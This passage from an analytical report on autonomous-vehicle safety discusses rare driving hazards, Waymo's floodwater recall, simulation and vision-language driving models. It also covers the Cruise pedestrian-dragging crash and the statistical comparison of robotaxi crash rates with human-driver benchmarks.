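where *N* is the number of meetings so far and *f₁* is the number of kinds met exactly once. After 100 million miles, either fleet in the table would have had about 1,000 meetings. With 1,000 kinds of hazard, about 368 would have appeared exactly once, so 37% of future meetings would be new. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would have appeared once, and 99% would be new. The answer depends on whether the engineers count a sofa and an armchair as one kind or two, so the sensible test is whether a fix for one also works for the other. Developers do not appear to have published such counts.

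### New objects, new combinations and missing responses

A self-driving car may meet an object that its detector has no category for, such as a horse-drawn carriage. Predicting which space is occupied helps the car handle such objects.

More often, the scene combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accident that blocks a lane, where the car in front moves into the oncoming lane to get past. Crashed cars, lane markings and overtaking all appear in ordinary recordings, but the driver has to infer that traffic in both directions is now sharing one lane. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty kinds of object, 20 road layouts, ten kinds of weather and light, and ten kinds of behaviour make 100,000 combinations, the number in the right-hand column of the table.

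The car may also recognise a hazard correctly but have no adequate response to it. Training on more images of the hazard will not help in that case, because the car already recognises it. For example, a Waymo recognised floodwater but still drove into it.

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's recall report (published by NHTSA as 26E026) states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The water swept it into a creek, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

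Slowing down is a good response to most uncertain hazards, but it helps much less in deep water. Suppose a car weighs 2,200 kilograms and has an underside of 4.7 by 1.9 metres, 15 centimetres above the road. If its body kept the water out, it would float in about 40 centimetres of water at any speed, and its tyres would lose much of their grip in shallower water. The depth is also hard to measure, because cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface.

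The car therefore has to decide based on a probability. If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 0.1%. That rule may be unworkable in a rainstorm. If one large puddle in 500 is too deep, a car that cannot tell deep puddles from shallow ones should, under the rule, stop at every large one.

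Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars out of situations that required the decision. On the day of the event, it changed its weather rules and maps to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo already had some warning, because another of its empty cars had been stranded in San Antonio floodwater earlier in April, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). That earlier incident is not in the recall report's chronology.

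The restrictions depended on accurate forecasts. Before the Atlanta storm, The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported that Waymo was adding safeguards and limiting access to areas prone to flash floods. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on the city during the afternoon rush hour, and streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. The Next Web later explained that Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on official alerts, so it had no signal to act on. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a 20-minute commute that took one of the newspaper's videographers two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. Waymo said only one car in the city had to be recovered. It suspended service there and in several Texas cities.

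No description of the final remedy appears to have become public by early December 2026. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software*, Waymo paused freeway rides later that month to update its software for construction zones and flooded roads, so it was evidently working on more than weather rules.

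### Searching logs and staging events

The cheapest source of rare events is driving that a fleet has already recorded. Developers search it for hard braking, for takeovers by human drivers and for moments when the software's plan differed sharply from what a person did. Zhu and colleagues describe one such search in detail:

1. A general-purpose vision-language model looks through the camera images, speeds and changes of direction and marks stretches that called for a real decision.
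2. The software keeps a stretch only if the driving model's error there exceeds its average for the route by at least half a metre.
3. It discards cases that do not cluster at one place on the map.

There is fairly good evidence that mined examples help. In Li Auto's study, adding examples of two difficult scenarios clearly reduced errors in those scenarios. But both scenarios were common enough to supply hundreds of examples, while a hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles would appear only about twice in 200 million miles of logs.

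A company with many customer cars has a better chance of recording that hazard. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day would encounter it about twice a week. The cars cannot upload everything they record, so software in each car has to select which moments to send. The software may miss an event in which the car drove smoothly through something it failed to detect.

Staged tests fill some of the gaps. On a closed track, engineers can pull a child dummy out from behind a van or flood a stretch of road to a known depth, and the car responds with its real sensors, brakes and tyres. But engineers can stage only events that somebody has thought of, and they can run each test only a small number of times. If a car completes 300 runs of one test without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in that test is below about 1%.

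### Generated scenes

A world model is a network that generates the next moment of a scene from the preceding moments and the car's latest action. It learns by predicting the next sensor measurements in real recordings. Developers can run closed-loop tests by letting the driving software steer through the generated scene, and they can often describe the scene they want in words. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) lists Wayve's GAIA-1 among the earlier models that can produce rare hazards for testing and training.

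Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

About two months later, the Waymo in San Antonio drove into the flood. The incident shows that generating a simulated hazard is only part of the work. Someone must also decide how the car should respond, and the software must learn to do that without stopping at every puddle. The world model may still have been useful, since the company may not yet have used it to test floods on fast roads.

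Zhu and colleagues ran a small test of generated training images. They used an image editor to add rain and dusk to recorded scenes, then adapted a driving model with and without the edited versions. On difficult test scenes also edited to show rain or dusk, training with the extra images reduced the average error from 1.88 metres to 1.29. On unedited scenes, the error fell from 1.43 metres to 1.41. Because the large gain was on edited test scenes, the model may partly have learned to cope with the editor's version of rain.

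### How far simulated events predict real ones

For a given set of hazards, the expected number of failures per mile is

F = Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ

where *fᵢ* is the chance that the car fails when it meets hazard *i*. A simulator can estimate *fᵢ* by running the event thousands of times with small variations. It cannot supply *λᵢ*, the real frequency of the event, and hazards that nobody thought to simulate are missing from the sum altogether.

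Even the estimate of *fᵢ* is hard to check, because engineers have so few real cases to compare it with. Suppose the software passes 10,000 simulated versions of an event and all three real ones in the logs. The three real passes alone are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Confidence in the simulated result therefore has to come mainly from how accurately the simulator reproduces common events, which engineers can check in large numbers.

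Simulation works well for some rare events. If a child runs out from behind a van, the outcome depends on lines of sight, reaction time and braking, all of which a developer can validate on ordinary drives. Floodwater is much harder to simulate. The simulator would have to correctly reproduce the water's depth, its reflections in the lidar data and the moment the car loses its grip, and dry-weather recordings contain none of these. A world model can produce a convincing picture of a flood and still get all three wrong.

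Results do not always carry over even from one simulator to another, as Sisask and colleagues found when they moved their self-play network to CARLA. Simulated tests are therefore better at revealing failures than at proving that a car is safe. Engineers can try to reproduce a specific failure on a track, but a car may pass a simulated test only because of something the simulator left out.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

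A car could also try to recognise that a scene is unlike its training data, without knowing what is wrong with it. One method uses the features that a network extracts from each image, a list of numbers *z*. Engineers calculate the average of these lists over the training images, *μ*, and a matrix *Σ* that records how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new image from the training data is then

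d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A large value means the features are unusual compared with their normal variation. Engineers can also compare the outputs of several networks, as they do to detect impaired sensors, or train a network to reconstruct images and look for those it reconstructs badly.

The main difficulty in detecting unfamiliar scenes is false alarms. Suppose a car averages 30 mph and checks for unfamiliar scenes once a second. If a new hazard appears once per 100,000 miles, the car makes 12 million checks for each one. A detector that is wrong once in 10,000 checks would give 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or one every 83 miles. A car could reasonably slow down a little that often, but not pull over. The same detector could be more useful for choosing which recordings to upload, because a false alarm there takes up only some storage and a few seconds of review.

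The features also have to separate the scenes that matter. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of the driving model ReCogDrive and found that difficult and ordinary moments at the same location were thoroughly mixed. A two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in the full list of numbers, and the researchers trained an extra input that separated the two groups. But this training required labelled examples of difficult moments, which a developer does not have for a hazard its cars have never encountered.

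A detector of this kind would have added little in San Antonio. The car had already identified the water as a possible danger.

### Models that reason about a scene

Driving logs contain few floods, but the internet contains many pictures and descriptions of them. This is the main reason for building vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision-language model trained on web text and images, then train it further to produce a trajectory. They hope the model will apply general knowledge, for instance that deep water can carry a car away, in situations missing from its driving data.

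Gao and colleagues use two models to plan the car's path. The first receives a front-camera image, the car's recent speeds and headings, and a route command. It describes the nearby road users and writes an instruction, such as to slow down quickly and move slightly to the right. The second model turns the image and the instruction into a path. The researchers trained both models using detailed descriptions of how the car had moved in each recording, written by a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

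HERMES, a system by Tang and colleagues, also uses two models. A large one in the cloud describes hazards and recommends a manoeuvre, and a smaller one in the car uses the advice to plan. NVIDIA's first Alpamayo model, Alpamayo-R1, writes out its reasoning and produces the path itself.

CLAP, a method by Zhu and colleagues, adapts a driving model to one location at a time without changing the model itself. Cars upload recordings of difficult moments at a location, such as a set of roadworks. A server then calculates 100 extra inputs that lower the model's error there, with a penalty for changing how the model handles ordinary moments. Other cars download these inputs as they approach the location.

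| Method | Test data | Comparison | Result | Closed-loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerVLA | Bench2Drive, 220 routes in CARLA | SimLingo, an earlier model of the same type | 90.7 points against 85.9; a gain of 8.0 points in 11 rare scenario types | Yes, in simulation |
| CLAP | Recordings from 42 difficult NAVSIM locations | The same three models without it | 24% less error in difficult moments | No |
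| HERMES | WOD-E2E, Waymo's recordings of rare situations | Recent end-to-end models | Better planning overall | No |
| Alpamayo-R1 | NVIDIA's recordings and simulated scenes | A version that outputs only a trajectory | Up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases; at least 25% fewer close encounters | Only for close encounters |

SteerVLA's result is the easiest to attribute to specific components, because the paper adds them one by one. Splitting the task between two models raised the score by 2.9 points, and the more detailed descriptions added another 1.9. The split also meant using two models of about a billion parameters each instead of one, so some of the first gain may come from size. On real recordings from nuScenes, SteerVLA did about as well as existing methods, although an open-loop test on that dataset is a poor measure of driving.

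The version of TransFuser that Nguyen and colleagues trained with cameras alone scored 91.6 on the same benchmark without a language model. TransFuser had a different training set and a wider view, so the difference between the two scores does not show that reasoning is useless. But CARLA draws its rare scenarios from a fixed list, and a model can do well on them by training on similar ones. Such a benchmark cannot easily test the supposed advantage of language models, their knowledge of events missing from the driving data.

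Computing time is another problem. In the simulator, SteerVLA made a new decision every twentieth of a second, but the simulation was paused for the 2.51 seconds each one took to compute. On a road, a car at 30 mph would travel 34 metres in that time, more than its whole stopping distance on dry tarmac. SteerVLA had not been optimised for speed, and NVIDIA's reasoning model took 99 milliseconds in road tests, which shows that such models can be fast enough. HERMES was tested with hazard descriptions prepared in advance, so its tests also left out the time a car would spend waiting for the cloud.

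CLAP's experiments provide the strongest evidence that knowledge in words does not necessarily lead to good driving. As a comparison, Zhu and colleagues gave each driving model a correct written warning about what lay ahead, such as "Construction zone ahead. Reduce speed, prepare for lane change." In difficult moments, the warning raised Alpamayo-R1.5's error by 4% and DriveVLA-W0's by 22%, and made almost no difference to ReCogDrive's. The models had not been trained to use such warnings, and SteerVLA's better result suggests that training on detailed instructions matters.

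Gao and colleagues observed the same weakness in individual scenes. An off-the-shelf model described a construction site roughly correctly but struggled to work out what the car should do next. In another scene, SimLingo correctly produced the instruction to slow down behind a blocking vehicle, but slowed too late and hit it. In both scenes, as in San Antonio, the system recognized the situation better than it responded to it.

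CLAP worked better than written warnings. It reduced the error in difficult moments by 33% for ReCogDrive, 24% for Alpamayo-R1.5 and 15% for DriveVLA-W0, without making ordinary driving worse. In an earlier trial at four locations, a separate set of inputs for each location cut ReCogDrive's error by 17%, compared with 10% for one shared set, even though the shared set was trained on four times as many difficult examples. This suggests that one general fix may not cover a whole category such as roadworks, though four locations are too few to settle the question.

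These figures call for some caution. The error is the average distance from a human driver's path over four seconds, which does not measure safety directly. The researchers also counted a moment as difficult partly because the unadapted model had done badly in it, which makes almost any change look somewhat better than it is. And they tested the method on new recordings from the same places it had adapted to, so it can help the second car to reach a set of roadworks but not the first.

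### When stopping is not safe

When a driverless car has no other safe option, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping or pulling over. This default is meant to cover every situation the designers did not foresee, so it has to be the right response in those situations.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but it hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the event as a side collision, and the default response was to pull over to clear the lane. The pedestrian was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

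Engineers whom Cruise hired to review the crash found that a side camera had a view of her legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed their software so they would stay put after some kinds of collision. California had already suspended its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

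Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But if driving over a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.01%. Once the car had hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, the chance was far higher. A safer default would be to stay still until the car had accounted for everyone it was tracking just before the impact.

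On 18 November 2026, a Waymo made the mistake of stopping in front of floodwater on Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that water from manholes had flooded two lanes and that the car blocked one of the few lanes still usable. A bystander who filmed the scene said the blocked lane was the shallowest of the flooded ones. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round the car, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026).

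Seven months after a Waymo drove into a flood, others were stopping in front of one. The public evidence does not establish that Waymo's fix for the first problem made the cars too cautious, because the recall concerned faster roads and Oak Street is a city street, where the software may always have been more cautious. But the cars did behave much as they would if their threshold for stopping were very low. One passenger said his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half.

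The storm also exposed a weakness in the weekly average of 36 unfamiliar hazards, which is calculated as if each encounter were independent. Bad weather, like the December power cut, brings the same hazard to many cars at once. The same passenger could no longer reach Waymo's support line. Another told the Chronicle that three specialists had needed half an hour to get her stopped car into the right-hand lane. A software fault can also affect many cars at once. In April 2026, a malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to The Next Web.

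Planners could handle these cases better if they scored a stop like any other trajectory, by estimating its risk to the passengers and to everyone else. A stop on a level crossing, in rising water or across a fire engine's route would then score badly, and the car might creep forward, reverse or turn round instead. The estimated risk should also rise the longer the car stays stopped, since blocking a lane may be safe for ten seconds but not for half an hour. This still depends on the car recognising where it has stopped, which the Cruise car did not do.

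Waymo suspended its San Francisco service on 18 November only after cars had begun to block streets. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company paused all service in the city before the next storms, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no date for its return.

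## What crash records say about these design choices

Recalls and investigations explain individual failures, but they do not show how often a fleet crashes compared with human drivers. To make that comparison, researchers divide crashes by miles driven. Waymo is the only operator of a large American fleet that publishes the mileage needed, so most of the evidence on driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

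### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, leaving out freeways:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
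| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row represents three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have made the count higher or lower. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

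The size of the benefit depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169; a car has limited control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

The method comes from peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. Waymo says the latest study covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Peer review checks the method, but the researchers were assessing their own employer.

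### Independent and insurance studies

IIHS, the American testing body, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

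Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The totals are reliable, but some categories contain very few crashes. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, so its rate for those could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

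Insurance claims provide another measure. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars with better safety equipment account for little of Waymo's advantage.

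### Disputes over the human benchmark

To build its benchmark for injury crashes, Waymo divides police-reported crashes by human mileage in each part of a city, then weights the results by where its own cars drive. In simplified form,

r = [ Σₖ wₖ (cₖ / mₖ) ] / (1 − u)

Here *wₖ* is the share of Waymo's miles driven in area *k*, *cₖ* is the number of human-driven vehicles in injury crashes there, and *mₖ* is the number of miles people drove there. The last term corrects for *u*, the share of injury crashes not reported to police. Waymo uses a national estimate of 32% for *u*. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

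Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends on the benchmark used. Teoh and colleagues found that its rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the difference, and the study's figures support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

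The two analyses also differ on how often people in San Francisco have injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between the two sources in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco a factor of about 3.6 remains, probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark and would be 47% below IIHS's uncorrected figure. The second comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because it reports injuries that people would not.

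Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study also happened on different roads and at different hours from the human crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and slower streets tend to produce milder injuries. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving then than people do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Nobody has the hourly human mileage needed to correct for this. Waymo's cities also had little or no snow, so the results do not cover winter driving.

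About half of the Waymos in IIHS's sample were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the 82% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment matches the reduction for injuries, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

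### Who hit whom

All of Waymo's crash rates include collisions that other drivers caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate. This requires no mileage data, so it can cover every company that reports to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 14 to 100, but very uncertain.

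A car that brakes abruptly could cause rear-end crashes without being legally at fault. If driverless cars often braked this way, people would hit them from behind more often than they hit each other. In IIHS's data, Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than the rate for human-driven cars. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the data do not prove a benefit, but they show no sign of a large braking problem.

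Both studies depend on what the companies wrote. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data to calculate the rear-end ratio.

### Tesla's taxis and Cruise

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its taxis in January 2026. In July it said the taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal filings through September, over nearly 2 million miles. Nine of them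 happened from May to July, so Tesla's claim depends on what counts as notable. Many of the taxi crashes were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) mentions a pothole hit at 5 mph and contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph.

If both mileage figures are right, there were nine crashes in roughly the first 400,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so the rate fell from about 23 per million miles to nine. That would contradict Motorhead's argument that crashes rose faster than mileage, but there are too few crashes to be sure of a real improvement.

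The filings include a driverless crash in September that sent someone to hospital. If that was the only crash with an injury, the rate is 0.5 per million miles, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 2.8. This interval includes Waymo's rate and IIHS's human rate for Austin (1.42), but not Waymo's human benchmark for Austin (3.25). Whether Tesla's taxis have so far proved safer than people therefore depends on which human benchmark one accepts.

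Tesla was also the only company to redact every description of its taxi crashes, until it released 17 of them in May 2026. Electrek judged in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* that most were not the system's fault. It describes two in which a remote worker took over a stuck car and crashed it, one into a fence at 8 mph and the other into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Motorhead counts five crashes under remote driving by September. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five and left the remote operator field blank in two, so a researcher who used only the data fields would blame the software for a person's driving.

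Before Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, it had 41 driverless crashes that IIHS considered reportable. Side-on collisions made up 29% of them, compared with 17% of Waymo's. The difference could reflect weaker driving at intersections, or that Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that without mileage data, nobody can calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

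### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths matter most and are the hardest outcome to measure. If a fleet is involved in *r* deaths per mile on average, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, then, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r < 3 / n

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

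Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026. At the Waymo figure of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 350 million by early December. But the rule requires that nobody died, and Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries because it considers the mileage too low for a separate result. As many as three of its crashes to June could have been fatal:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles |
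|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, according to IIHS's data. Waymo would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate. With 271.3 million miles, it could have been involved in one fatal crash, but not two, and still shown a lower rate.

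IIHS found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving. At the human rate, the expected number was 1.1, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Why fleet comparisons cannot isolate a design choice

If Tesla's taxis turned out to crash twice as often as Waymo's, that ratio alone would not show why. The two companies differ in sensors, maps, training data and the use of remote driving, and their taxis operate in different cities, at different speeds and hours. Undisclosed rates of remote help make it even harder to tell how much each difference contributed.

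Comparing fleets within one city removes some of the differences between them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared Uber drivers, supervised self-driving cars, and driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco. But Waymo and Cruise had different sensors, software and staff.

Comparisons with human drivers also do not show which design choices prevent crashes. A computer does not drink or look at a phone, so almost any competent system would avoid some of the crashes that people cause, whatever its sensors. Waymo's low crash rate at intersections could come from lidar that detects crossing traffic early, a planner that heavily penalises running red lights, or lower speeds, and the crash records are consistent with all three.

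### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Sensor-removal experiments change one thing at a time, but mostly in simulation. On the road, the nearest equivalent is to compare a fleet before and after a single change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the crash rate from *r₁* to *r₂* at the usual 95% confidence level, a company needs roughly

m = 7.85 (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

miles in each period. With Waymo's current rates and 4 million miles a week, this gives:

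| Effect of the change | Miles needed in each period | Time for each period |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes halve | 70 million | 18 weeks |
| Injury crashes fall by 10% | 2.2 billion | 11 years |
| Serious-injury crashes halve | 4.3 billion | 20 years |

Waymo combines all its software and hardware versions in its published results. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, which is true for serious injuries. But Waymo now drives enough miles to detect a large change in injuries of any kind within a year, and a combined total could hide a recent version that drives worse than earlier ones.

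The season can also change between two periods, and a company may add districts or release other updates. It could control for these changes by giving an update to a random half of its cars and comparing the halves over the same weeks in the same cities. Waymo could compare its fifth- and sixth-generation sensors this way if both ran the same software. Tesla has made a rougher test possible by ending its 11 pm limit in Austin, where Loynds reports that its taxis now run around the clock. Comparing the fleet's crash rate after 11 pm with its rate earlier in the evening would give some evidence of how well cameras work late at night, though traffic and the number of drunk drivers also change with the hour.

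To measure smaller effects, developers can run the old and new versions of a component through the same recorded near misses and count the cases where only one version crashes. This requires far fewer miles because both versions face identical situations, but the other road users in a replay may not react as they would have on the street. Companies already have these recordings. Outsiders would need access to them, or at least a federal rule requiring crash reports to state which sensors and software version the car was using, along with monthly mileage for each.
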